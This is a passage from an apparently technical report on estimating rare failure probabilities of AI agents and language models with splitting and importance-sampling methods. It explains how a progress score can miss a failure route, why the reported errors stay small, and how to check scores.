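where p̂ is the estimate from one run and p is the true probability. Every occupied bin must receive at least one child, and the algorithm must draw children from a bin in proportion to their weights. The evaluator can otherwise divide the copies among the bins in any way.

Both results concern the average over infinitely many runs, so they don't guarantee that a typical run is close to the truth. They also don't apply to every quantity an evaluator might calculate from the runs. For example, the share of runs that find a particular route depends on the score.

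### Two routes, one ladder

Now suppose the program counts every failure correctly. Route A has six steps, each passed with a probability of 0.1, and route B passes no levels before the data are gone. To keep the routes separate, assume that an agent never takes route B after reaching level 1. A run with 1,000 starts will produce 0.01 failures by route B on average.

| Route B failures in the run | Share of runs | Approximate estimate | Contribution to the average |
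|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 0.000001 | 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One | 0.99% | 0.001 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two or more | 0.005% | 0.002 or more | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last column adds up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the true probability, but no single run gives an estimate near this value. About 99 percent of runs give estimates that are 11 times too low, and nearly all the others give estimates about 91 times too high. The problem can't be detected from the error calculated in a typical run, because that error reflects only the variation on route A.

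An evaluator who gets 0.001 after several estimates near one in a million might suspect a bug and discard the result. But the average is correct only if it includes the high runs. Discarding them, or reporting the median of many runs, brings the estimate back to about one in a million, as if the program had left out route B.

Averaging more runs helps, but slowly. Ten runs have a 90 percent chance of containing no failures by route B, and 100 runs have a 37 percent chance. If exactly one of 100 runs contains such a failure, their average is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the correct value. Reducing the error to 10 percent would take about 8,300 runs, or 8.3 million starts. Ordinary sampling would need about 9.1 million trajectories for the same precision. The splitting runs would also simulate about 40 million continuations from levels on route A, which tell the evaluator nothing about route B.

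Making more copies or adding levels on route A wouldn't change this. Starting more trajectories in each run would, as the next table shows.

| Starting trajectories | Runs with a route B failure | What one such failure adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.000001 |

Some asymmetry remains even with a perfect score. Bréhier and colleagues point out that, when the event is extremely rare for the number of trajectories N, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability approximately follows a log-normal distribution. Its median is

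exp(−|ln p| / 2N).

For a probability of one in a million and 1,000 trajectories, the formula gives 0.993, so the typical run is only 0.7 percent too low. With ten trajectories it gives about 0.5, although it is less reliable for so few. The factor of 11 in the example therefore comes from the score, not from splitting itself.

### When a route scores low at first

A score may respond to route B too late. Suppose the agent writes a harmful migration script in one trajectory out of 2,000. The script still has a 0.2 chance of passing review and then a 0.1 chance of deleting data, so the probability of route B remains 10⁻⁵. The score does not respond to the script while the agent is working and rises only when the script enters review.

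The algorithm has two checkpoints before the score rises. At each one, it keeps a low-scoring prefix with probability 0.1 and multiplies its weight by ten if it survives. This meets the conditions for an unbiased estimate. However, 1,000 starts produce an average of only 0.5 harmful scripts, and an average of 0.005 remain after two checkpoints. In 99.5 percent of runs, no harmful script is left to copy when the score rises.

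If a script does survive, its weight is 0.1. Even if the algorithm then makes enough copies to precisely measure the script's 0.02 chance of deleting data, the script adds 0.002 to the estimate, about 180 times the true total.

| How the algorithm treats route B | Runs in which route B contributes | Size of one contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The score never rises, and no prefixes are removed | 1% | 0.001 |
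| The score rises at review, after two rounds of removal | 0.5% | 0.002 |
| The score rises at review, and no prefixes are removed | 39% | 0.00002 |

All three treatments give the right average, but the second, which responds to route B late, gives less reliable estimates than ignoring the route completely. By the time the score rises, the algorithm has usually discarded the prefixes that led to route B.

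Weighted ensembles and twisted sequential Monte Carlo can miss a failure route because they remove prefixes before anyone knows how they would have ended. The adaptive algorithm described in the first section runs each trajectory to the end before discarding any, so a script that enters review raises the trajectory's highest score in time to save it. But experiments in physics with two routes show that adaptive splitting can favour a route that scores well early over one that scores well late.

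### Two channels in a simple landscape

Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle moving randomly across a two-dimensional landscape with two deep valleys. The particle starts near the left valley, and the rare event is reaching the right valley before falling back. It can take a lower route over a single ridge or an upper route through a shallow basin. The researchers compared several scores, including the particle's distance from the left valley and its horizontal position.

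The particle has to move right and away from the start, so both scores seem reasonable. But on the upper route it first has to climb over a ridge while moving little to the right, so its horizontal score is low during the difficult part. The table gives the results of two million runs with each score, with 100 trajectories per run.

| | Distance from start | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a nonzero estimate | 81% | 99% |
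| Share of these that found only the upper route | 45% | 0.08% |
| Average estimate in those runs | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Share that found only the lower route | 52% | 98% |
| Average estimate in those runs | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Share that found both routes | 3% | 2% |
| Average over all runs | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

With the horizontal score, almost every run found only the lower route and gave an estimate about a third of the distance score's average. The few runs that found only the upper route gave estimates about 4,000 times higher. The two scores' overall averages differ, but the horizontal score's average is so uncertain that they are consistent.

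Bréhier and colleagues estimated the probability of each route separately to see where the uncertainty came from. The scores gave similar estimates for the lower route, 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the upper route, the distance score gave 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ and the horizontal score gave 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, with a confidence interval about 80 times as wide. The horizontal score therefore gives a good estimate for the lower route but almost no information about the upper route, which supplies about 70 percent of the probability.

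Choosing the score with the smaller share of runs returning zero would have meant choosing the worse one. The distance score was better, but it returned zero in 19 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for the horizontal score. The upper basin lies close to the distance score's top threshold, so trajectories often got stuck there and their copies fell back to the start without reaching the right valley. With the horizontal score, most runs found the less important route.

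Even with the better score, only 3 percent of successful runs found both routes. In one run with 20 trajectories that used the horizontal score, every final trajectory descended from just two ancestors. The failures from a single run are therefore a poor guide to how many routes exist. The share of runs that find a route doesn't estimate the route's probability either, because that share depends on the score. To compare routes, the evaluator has to add up the weights of each route's failures in each run and average these sums over all runs, including runs where the sum is zero.

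### Apparent bias

An unbiased method can look biased when there are too few runs. Researchers call this apparent bias, and Glasserman and co-authors discussed it in their work on splitting in the 1990s. Bréhier and colleagues saw it when they compared the confidence intervals from different scores. With a small number of runs, the intervals didn't overlap, even though they were all for the same probability. More runs made them overlap, but the number needed grew as the event became rarer, and six million runs weren't enough in the rarest case.

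The average moved in jumps because a few runs dominated it. At a true probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, the largest 100 of six million estimates supplied roughly 77 percent of the horizontal score's average, compared with about 10 percent for the distance score. Before one of these rare runs appears, the average looks stable, so an evaluator may conclude it has converged.

A second landscape helped separate the effect of having two routes from the effect of rarity. Its two coordinates, x and y, both had to increase for the particle to cross. One version had a single route, along which x and y rose together. All four scores that Bréhier and colleagues tried gave similarly precise estimates there, even at the lowest temperature. Another version had two equally likely routes, one on which x rose first and one on which y rose first. In that version, estimates from a score based only on x fluctuated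 much more than those from the other three scores, which treated the routes alike.

A similar problem could arise with the coding agent. Suppose a failure requires both production access and a destructive script, in either order. A score that counts only access rises early in trajectories that get access first, but late in those that write the script first. The algorithm then copies the first group far more, although both groups may be equally dangerous.

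Bréhier and colleagues suggest a way to recognise a good score when there are several routes to failure. Each route's share of the trajectories that reach a given level shouldn't change much from one level to the next. In the two-route example, route B supplies 91 percent of the failures but none of the trajectories between levels 1 and 5, so the ladder violates this rule. The rule is harder to use when the evaluator doesn't know that route B exists.

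### When the more common route disappears

Rolland and Simonnet studied a similar landscape in more detail, using up to 50,000 trajectories per run. They varied the temperature, which determines how strongly the particle moves at random. Most crossings use the lower route at high temperatures because it is shorter, and the upper route at low temperatures because its highest ridge is lower. The change happens gradually, around an inverse temperature β of 5.

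With a score based on horizontal position, the algorithm found both routes at high temperatures. At low temperatures it usually found only the lower route, although the upper one had become more common, so the estimates fell too fast as the temperature dropped. In theory, the crossing probability shrinks roughly like e^(−2.32β), where 2.32 is the height of the ridge on the upper route. The estimates shrank at close to e^(−2.6β), which corresponds to the ridge on the lower route. With each increase of one in β, the typical estimate fell by a further factor of about 1.3 relative to the true probability, and at low temperatures the estimates were less than a tenth of the true probability.

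The spread between runs was largest near the change of routes, where some runs found the upper route and others didn't. At lower temperatures, where nearly all the runs took the wrong route, the spread fell back to about the level that theory predicts for an ideal score.

Missing the upper route also distorted how long the sampled crossings took. A particle on that route spends a long time in the basin, and this time grows exponentially as the temperature falls. With the horizontal score, the average duration of a crossing grew at first as the temperature fell, but then dropped to the much shorter time typical of the lower route. An evaluator of a coding agent could likewise be misled about how failures happen, as well as how often. If every sampled failure involves a stolen key, the developer may focus only on protecting keys while most of the real failures come from migration scripts.

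More trajectories helped the algorithm find the upper route, but each increase helped only down to a certain temperature. Rolland and Simonnet conclude from a simplified three-state model that the number of trajectories needed to get the durations right grows exponentially with β. The problem disappeared when they used h itself as the score. The algorithm also found the upper route when the score gave some credit for moving up as well as right, so a rough correction was enough once the researchers knew which direction the score had left out.

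Rolland and Simonnet weren't sure whether some of the error would remain even with infinitely many trajectories. The theorem by Bréhier and colleagues rules out a lasting bias in the estimated probability if the algorithm is implemented correctly. But Rolland and Simonnet's algorithm copied trajectories from the first point at or above the current level, instead of strictly above it, which Bréhier and colleagues found to cause bias. This probably had little effect here, because the results were the same with time steps ten times larger and ten times smaller.

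These landscapes have only two dimensions, and the researchers knew both routes in advance. The experiments show that a plausible score can hide the more important route even in a simple system. They don't show how often AI agents have failure routes that are hidden in this way.

### The same problem in subset simulation

Subset simulation changes complete inputs instead of copying prefixes, but it also uses a score to move from level to level. In *The geometry of limit state function graphs and subset simulation*, Breitung (2019) gives counterexamples in which using the score moves the samples toward the wrong failure region.

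For example, suppose the input is a number drawn from a standard bell curve, and the system fails if it is above 5 (probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷) or below −4 (probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵). The score rises steadily with positive inputs. For negative inputs, it stays at zero down to −3.5 and then climbs steeply. A first sample of 1,000 inputs has a 79 percent chance of containing none below −3.5. If none does, the levels move up on the positive side. To reach the other failure region through small changes, a sample would then have to pass through inputs that score below the current level, which the algorithm rejects. The typical estimate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, more than 100 times too low.

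RARETRAP could miss failures in a similar way, because it looks for new prompts near those that already produce unusually long responses. If some prompts cause endless responses but all their neighbours get short ones, the levels won't guide the search to them. The paper's comparisons with direct sampling wouldn't reveal such isolated prompts if their total probability were one in a million.

### Evidence from language models

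In the most relevant language-model experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling. The table gives the estimates at each threshold, in units of 10⁻⁵, with reference values from ordinary sampling.

| Toxicity threshold | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | LMTailRisk | Weighted ensemble, terminal scorer | Weighted ensemble, activations then scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
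| 5 (original) | 4.39 | 4.72 | 4.53 | 4.41 | 4.23 |
| 4.5 | 6.58 | 5.53 | 5.25 | 6.95 | 6.77 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.65 | 7.79 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 33.0 | 28.5 |

All four methods gave estimates within 8 percent of the reference on the original definition, so checking against that definition wouldn't have revealed a problem. At a threshold of 3, the twisted method gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴, while the reference was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴.

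The difference is larger for just the stories that the new definition added, which have a reference probability of 2.45 × 10⁻⁴. The twisted method's estimate rose by only 27 percent of this amount and LMTailRisk's by 31 percent. The estimate from the weighted ensemble that used activations rose by 99 percent of it.

Liu and colleagues explain the shortfall by considering an ideal sampler for the original event. It would generate only stories that meet the original definition, so stories that only the new definition includes would never appear. Reweighting can't recover them, so the estimate is biased at any sample size. A weighted ensemble generates all its text with the original model, so its samples remain valid for a new definition.

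The actual twisted sampler wasn't ideal, since it produced some of the newly included stories. If it could have produced all of them, its estimate may have been unbiased in principle but low in practice because the runs missed rare stories with large weights. We can't tell from the averages whether this happened or whether the sampler was unable to produce some of the stories at all. The evaluator could also train a new twist for the new definition, but only after realising that the old definition was too narrow.

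This experiment used one prompt and a 33-million-parameter model. Its new failures were closely related to the old ones, only less toxic. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be lowering the failure threshold from 100,000 deleted records to 1,000, rather than adding migration scripts to a test built around stolen keys. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a weighted ensemble would recover failures that its bins don't separate from ordinary behaviour. In that case, the ensemble's estimates would still be unbiased, but they could be as erratic as those in the two-route example.

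The random bins that Liu and colleagues used as a control come closer to that situation, and most of those runs returned zero. The jailbreak results are less clear. Nine of the twelve averages fell below their reference values, as one would expect if most runs missed rare, heavily weighted successes. But each average came from only five runs, and the twelve averages share three reference values, so a few errors in those values could produce much of the pattern.

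Yang and colleagues report a more extreme outcome in their September 2026 paper, where a sampler guided by a score found no events when the true probability was below about 10⁻⁵. An unbiased method often returns an estimate of zero when its score is uninformative, and any method returns zero when it excludes every route to the event. The result shows that following a score isn't enough to reach very rare events in a language model, but not which of these problems occurred.

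## Why the reported variance stays small

In the example with two failure routes, 99 percent of estimation runs miss route B and give an estimate about 11 times too low. The error bar calculated from such a run reflects only the variation on route A, whichever formula the evaluator uses.

### Error bars from a single run

The simplest method uses the fraction of continuations that reached each level. If the continuations at a stage succeed or fail independently, the relative variance of the whole estimate is about

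Σ (1 − fₖ)/sₖ, for k = 1 to 6,

where sₖ is the number that reached level k and fₖ is the fraction. For the worked run in the first section, the sum is 0.056, which gives an error of about 24 percent. The estimate of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ then has a 95 percent interval from about 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. With route B included, the true probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, about seven times the top of that interval.

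The formula assumes that all prefixes at a level are equally dangerous, so it can be badly wrong even for a single route. In an earlier example, 1 percent of the prefixes at one level were dangerous, and the algorithm copied each prefix 1,000 times. A run with one dangerous prefix produces about 100 failures at that stage, and the formula gives an error of 10 percent, even though all the failures come from the same prefix.

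With adaptive levels, the fractions contain even less information. As Wang and colleagues point out, the algorithm places each intermediate level so that a chosen share of the samples passes, and only the last fraction is random. The formula therefore gives nearly the same error for a good score as for a bad one. When the algorithm replaces one trajectory at a time, the idealised formula gives an error of 12 percent for any estimate of one in a million from 1,000 trajectories.

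### Counting families instead of failures

A better method follows the ancestry of the failures. With fixed levels and a fixed number of copies, the 1,000 starting trajectories grow into 1,000 independent families. Let Yᵢ be the total weight of the failures in family i, where a failure that passed all five levels has a weight of 10⁻⁵. The estimate p̂ is the average of the Yᵢ, and its variance is about

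Σ (Yᵢ − p̂)² / (n(n − 1)), with n = 1,000.

This formula allows the prefixes at a level to differ. If one dangerous prefix produces nearly all the failures, one family has nearly all the weight, and the formula gives an error near 100 percent.

The 95 failures give only about as much precision as 18 independent ones, because failures in the same family share the early steps that made them dangerous. Under the example's probabilities, about 29 percent of the 112 trajectories that reached level 1 would have descendants that fail, so the 95 failures would come from about 32 families. Treating the failures as independent would give an error of 10 percent instead of 23 percent.

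In adaptive splitting and weighted ensembles, the families compete for a limited number of places, so they are not independent and the simple formula doesn't apply. A small number of families is still a useful warning sign. In one run by Bréhier and colleagues, for example, 20 final trajectories had only two ancestors.

The table compares the two methods on the worked run and on a version where one of the 888 low-scoring trajectories deletes the data by route B. The table assumes the program gives this trajectory the top score and makes 100,000 copies of it.

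| | No route B failure | One route B failure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |
| Error from stage fractions | 24% | 14% |
| Error from families | About 23% | 100% |

For the run whose estimate is 91 times too high, the formula based on stage fractions gives a smaller estimated error than the family method does, because it counts the 100,000 copies as separate successes. The family method shows that almost the whole estimate depends on one trajectory, but only in the 1 percent of runs that contain such a trajectory.

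The true standard deviation of a run's estimate is about 10⁻⁴, or nine times the true probability, so the true variance is about 10⁻⁸. The family method's variance estimate is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in 99 percent of runs, which is far too low, and about 10⁻⁶ in the rest. These values average to 10⁻⁸, so the variance estimate is unbiased, like the probability estimate.

### Error bars from repeated runs

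The evaluator can also repeat the whole run several times with fresh randomness and average the estimates. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by the square root of the number of runs. This method needs no variance formula for the algorithm, and it includes the effects of shared ancestry and uneven prefixes. It works just as well for adaptive levels and weighted ensembles.

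The table shows what 20 runs would typically give in the two-route example.

| Route B failures in 20 runs | Chance | Average estimate | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5% |
| One | 16% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 98% |
| Two or more | 2% | 10⁻⁴ or more | Usually about 70% |

In the first row, the estimate is 11 times too low, but the reported error has shrunk because averaging reduced the noise on route A. The true standard deviation of a 20-run average is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the true probability and more than 400 times the reported value.

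A standard 95 percent interval from 20 runs contains the true probability only when at least one run has found route B, which happens 18 percent of the time. The intervals that contain the true probability are so wide that they include zero, so an evaluator who prefers narrow intervals would choose ones that miss it.

### Why the central limit theorem doesn't help

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Cérou and Guyader prove a version for adaptive splitting as the number of trajectories goes to infinity, but the number needed to get close to that limit depends on the problem.

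In the two-route example, averages of 20 runs cluster near 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, so their distribution is far from normal. The clusters merge only when a typical set of runs contains several route B failures. A set would need 1,000 runs, or a million starts, to contain ten on average. A million ordinary trajectories without splitting would also contain about ten.

The theorem depends on the expected number of failures on the route with the largest weights, and more copies on route A don't increase that number.

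Cérou and Guyader warn that importance sampling can do worse than ordinary sampling when a rare event has two or more likely ways of happening. They cite Glasserman and Wang's explanation that analyzing an estimator's average guarantees nothing about the average of its square. The proof that splitting is unbiased doesn't guarantee anything about the average square either.

### Why the effective sample size can look healthy

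Evaluators often check weighted samples with the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of sample i. It equals the number of samples if all the weights are the same, and it approaches one if a single weight dominates. In the worked run, all 95 failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 95, the highest possible value. It doesn't account for the failures' shared ancestry or for the missing route.

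Adding one route B failure with its full weight lowers the effective sample size to about one. If the program instead stores this failure as 100,000 copies of equal weight, the effective sample size is 100,095. The estimate is the same in both cases, so the diagnostic depends on how the program stores the failure.

Yang and colleagues analyse the problem for importance sampling. They divide the effective sample size of the observed failures by the number of failures observed. With unlimited samples, this ratio equals 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far the sampler's mix of failures is from the original model's. But χ² depends most on the failures that the sampler produces too rarely, and a limited batch is least likely to contain those.

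Suppose an importance sampler produces route B in one failure out of 1,000, although it accounts for ten out of eleven failures under the original agent. If weights are equal within each route, then

1 + χ² = (1/11)²/0.999 + (10/11)²/0.001 ≈ 826,

and the true ratio is about 0.1 percent. A batch of 100 failures has a 90 percent chance of containing only route A. All its weights are then equal, and the measured ratio is 100 percent.

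Yang and colleagues show the same effect in a small constructed example, where most batches contain no samples from the neglected side of the event, so their χ² estimates are far too low. They still use the ratio to adjust their training, but only as coarse feedback on the observed weights. Similarly, in the earlier toxic-story experiments, two guides had almost the same effective sample size although one was nearly six times as efficient.

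### What a single estimate can rule out

A run can still support a limited statement without any estimate of its variance. Markov's inequality says that if p̂ is never negative and its average is p, then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(p̂ ≥ p/δ) ≤ δ.

If the estimate were more than 20 times too high in over 5 percent of runs, those runs alone would raise the average estimate above p. The evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident that p is greater than p̂/20. For the worked run, this gives a lower bound on p of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸. This bound is low, but it is valid regardless of which routes to failure the run missed.

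In the 1 percent of runs that find route B, the estimate is 0.001 and the lower bound is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the true probability. The bound is wrong in those runs, but the guarantee allows it to be wrong in up to 5 percent of all runs.

Repeated runs give a stronger lower bound on p. The same inequality implies that the chance that 20 independent estimates are all at least p/0.86 is at most 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident that p is more than 0.86 times the smallest of the 20 estimates. In the example, the smallest would typically be about 6 × 10⁻⁷, so the lower bound is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, ten times the bound from a single run.

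Nothing similar limits how far the estimate can fall below the true probability. A method is unbiased if it returns zero in 99 percent of runs and 100 times the true probability in the rest, so the true probability can be much higher than a low estimate. The upper bound in the section on twist functions also required a real failure drawn at its natural frequency.

The starting trajectories do give a crude upper bound on the probability of failure by route B. If none of 1,000 starts fails by that route, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the probability is below about 0.003. But this bound is 3,000 times the splitting estimate, and it comes from treating the starts as an ordinary sample, so the copying on route A does not lower it.

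### The direction of SCARCE's guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for SCARCE, their version of subset simulation. At each level, they compare the running estimate P̂ₗ with Pₗ, the true probability of passing the levels that the run has set so far. Their result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P̂ₗ ≤ Pₗ/δ at every level l.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence. For example, someone who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5 percent chance of ever holding 20 dollars. The ratio P̂ₗ/Pₗ also starts at one and, under the paper's assumptions, doesn't rise on average from one level to the next. The same limit therefore applies to the ratio, even if the evaluator watches the run and decides when to stop.

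Wang and colleagues call the result an "upper envelope". It is an upper limit on the estimate, so it gives a lower limit on the failure probability, equal to δ times the estimate. The appendix's closing summary calls the reported probability a valid upper bound, but that doesn't follow from the inequality, because an estimate of zero satisfies it whatever the true probability is.

The guarantee requires the last level to coincide with the failure itself and the samples at that level to follow the correct distribution. At each level, the expected value of the estimated fraction, given the run so far, must also be no higher than the true fraction. SCARCE fixes the intermediate fractions at a value such as 0.1, in which case at least 10 percent of the true distribution must lie above each new level.

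A level chosen from a limited sample will miss that target about half the time. With 1,000 independent samples, the true fraction would typically differ from 0.1 by about 0.01. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite sample doesn't guarantee the condition, though they consider it satisfied in their experiments. The practical effect is probably small, because with that many independent samples the ratio of 0.1 to the true fraction would average only about 1 percent above one.

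The version for jailbreaks also multiplies the estimate by a correction for precision and recall. The proof treats this correction as a known constant, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the labelled examples used to calculate it.

Even when all the conditions hold, the limit is loose. At 95 percent confidence, it allows an estimate 20 times too high, whereas SCARCE's average estimates on handwritten digits were within 0.3 percent of the reference value. Wang and colleagues therefore present the limit as a qualitative guarantee.

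### Measuring error when the true probability is known

On a test problem with a known answer, researchers can measure the error directly instead of estimating a variance, but the choice of measure matters. The usual one, mean squared relative error, averages (p̂/p − 1)² over repeated runs. Yang and colleagues point out that an underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801.

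In the two-route example, the true mean squared relative error is about 83. Twenty runs that all miss route B give about 0.83, a hundred times less. Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two invented estimators, one of which is usually too low and occasionally far too high. Over a million estimates, it ranks as the worse of the two, but a sample of about a hundred can miss the high values and reverse the ranking.

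They use the quantile log error instead, which is the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(p̂/p)|

over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that at least 95 percent of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. In the two-route example, the quantile log error is about 1.2, compared with about 0.2 for a score that gives a 23 percent error on all routes. Twenty runs are usually enough to show the difference, because the measure responds to the low estimates that typical runs produce.

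Yang and colleagues tested their method with 500 estimates per event, each from 128 samples. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the quantile log error averaged 1.17, which is a factor of about 15.

The quantile log error is infinite if more than 5 percent of runs return zero, however good the other runs are, because an estimate of zero counts as infinitely wrong. It also ignores the worst 5 percent of estimates, however wrong they are. If the toxic-story results come from 34 runs, as the percentages imply, the terminal scorer returned zero twice and the best activation guide once. That difference of one run would make the error infinite for the scorer and finite for the guide.

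*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a loss that can penalise underestimates more heavily. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth over the range between the truth and the estimate, with more weight on probabilities near zero. A larger α increases that extra weight. The factor in front makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of the estimate to the truth, so the same relative error gives about the same loss for common and rare events. At α = 1.5, underestimating by some factor gives the same loss as overestimating by that factor. Above 1.5, underestimating gives the larger loss.

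The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The paper suggests setting ε to 0.01 times the smallest probability in the test, divided by the largest error factor of interest. The table uses this rule with a largest factor of 1,000.

| Estimate | Squared relative error | Log error | Loss, α = 1.5 | Loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 times too low (typical run) | 0.83 | 1.04 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
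| 11 times too high | 100 | 1.04 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 91 times too high (run with route B) | 8,100 | 1.96 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | About 630 | About 100,000 |

At α = 2, the typical underestimate adds more to the average loss than the rare overestimate, so a small set of runs gives nearly the right average loss even if none finds route B. The loss from an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. Making ε 100 times smaller would raise that loss about tenfold at α = 1.5 and a hundredfold at α = 2. When many estimates are zero, a comparison of methods therefore depends partly on the arbitrary choice of ε.

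An earlier benchmark used the loss with α = 2 and no ε, so an estimate of zero received an infinite loss. To avoid this, the benchmark adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This adjustment is impossible in a real evaluation, where the true probability is unknown.

Without the factor in front of the integral, the loss is proper, which means that someone unsure of the true probability does best by reporting its expected value. Suppose an evaluator thinks the failure probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶ or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, depending on whether route B exists. Without the factor, the best report is the average, 6 × 10⁻⁶. With it, the best report is still the average at α = 2, but at α = 1.5 it gives less weight to the worse possibility and falls to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, the same as under squared log error.

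In the paper's experiments, GA-AMLS did better than QLD on two of the three models at α = 1.5 and tied on the third. QLD, which tends to overestimate, did better at α = 2. A developer deciding whether an agent is safe to release may prefer the ranking at α = 2, while one deciding which of many alarms to investigate may prefer the ranking at α = 1.5.

Both measures depend on how accurate the reference probabilities are. The paper's references came from 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected only about four times in that many inputs, which gives a relative error of 48 percent, so part of the loss on the rarest targets comes from noise in the reference.

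## Checking and repairing a progress score

An estimation run can't reveal which routes to failure its own progress score misses, so the evaluator needs other evidence. Scoring a recorded failure takes the least compute because the agent doesn't have to run again. Checking against a second score requires another set of runs. Running ordinary trajectories without splitting takes the most compute, but it can uncover a failure that nobody imagined.

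### Replaying known failures

The evaluator replays a failure by cutting its transcript at the run's checkpoints and scoring each prefix, using only the records that existed at that checkpoint. The score should rise well before the end. If it rises only when the data disappear, the failure has already happened and copying the run no longer helps the algorithm.

A score can rise too late to help, because the algorithm may already have dropped the trajectory. The evaluator can check for this using the survival rates from a trial run. In the earlier example where the score responds late to route B, it rises when the harmful script enters review. By then the prefix has passed two checkpoints with a survival chance of 0.1 at each, so the algorithm would have kept it only 1 percent of the time.

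The replay also shows how much weight the estimator would give the failure. In the two-route example, a single route B failure adds a thousand times the typical estimate. If one replayed failure would add more than the whole estimate, the run was too small to measure that route, regardless of the estimate's error bar.

Failures to replay can come from past incidents or from testers who provoke them with special prompts. They only have to be failures that this agent could really produce, and don't have to occur at their natural frequency as they did for the upper bound on a twisted estimate.

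Failures found with a score are a biased sample for testing that score. All 95 failures in the worked run passed all five levels, so replaying them would show no failures that skip a level. Better test cases come from ordinary sampling, runs guided by a different score, and testers who know what counts as a failure but haven't seen the score.

A perfect record on only a few independent failures proves little. If ten failures drawn at their natural frequency all pass, the score could still miss up to 26 percent of failures, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that bound below 5 percent takes 59 failures that all pass. In the two-route example, finding each failure takes about 91,000 ordinary trajectories. A single failure would probably reveal the ladder's flaw, though, since ten out of eleven failures follow route B.

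### Comparing differently built scores

Every valid estimator of the same probability has the same average, whichever score guides it. Bréhier and Lelièvre therefore suggest estimating the probability with two scores and checking whether the confidence intervals overlap. Bréhier and colleagues also recommend varying the number of trajectories and the number replaced per round, and adding runs until the intervals overlap.

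Suppose 20 runs with the route A ladder give an average estimate of 10⁻⁶, with a reported error of 5 percent. Ten larger runs with a score that also follows migration scripts give an average of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, with an error of 10 percent. The gap is about nine standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The evaluator should then compare the estimates for each route separately. If they differ only for route B, the ladder has probably missed that route. If they also differ for route A, the cause may be a software error, such as a badly restored environment.

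The evaluator shouldn't combine the two results with the usual method, which weights each one by the inverse of its variance. That would give 99.8 percent of the weight to the lower estimate, because missing route B also made that estimate's error bar small. The combined value would be 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, almost as wrong as the ladder's estimate.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. The table gives results from the two-channel landscape that Bréhier and colleagues simulated, at the lowest temperature they tabulated, with six million runs per score. The last column leaves out each score's 100 largest estimates.

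| Score | Average of all runs | Average without the largest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Closeness to the target | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Horizontal position | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A batch of 10,000 runs has about an 85 percent chance of containing none of these very large estimates, so the last column is close to what most evaluators would see. An evaluator who compared only two scores, closeness to the target and horizontal position, would find that their estimates agree well but are about four times too low. Both scores increase with movement to the right, so both undervalue the upper route.

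For the coding agent, the second score should therefore draw on different information from the first. A ladder based on access logs and a judge whose rubric lists the same access milestones would probably miss the same failures. It would be better to pair the ladder with a score based on pending changes to the database, or with a judge that reads the transcript and answers an open question about how the data could be lost.

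Comparing two scores need not reduce precision. If two equally good scores each get half the budget, each estimate has a 41 percent larger error, but their plain average is as precise as one estimate from the full budget. The average is less precise only when one of the scores is poor, which is what the comparison is meant to detect.

### Keeping part of the budget unsplit

Two scores can miss the same failures, but ordinary trajectories don't depend on any score. If a failure has probability q, the chance that n ordinary trajectories contain none is (1 − q)ⁿ. When no failures are observed, setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound on q of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

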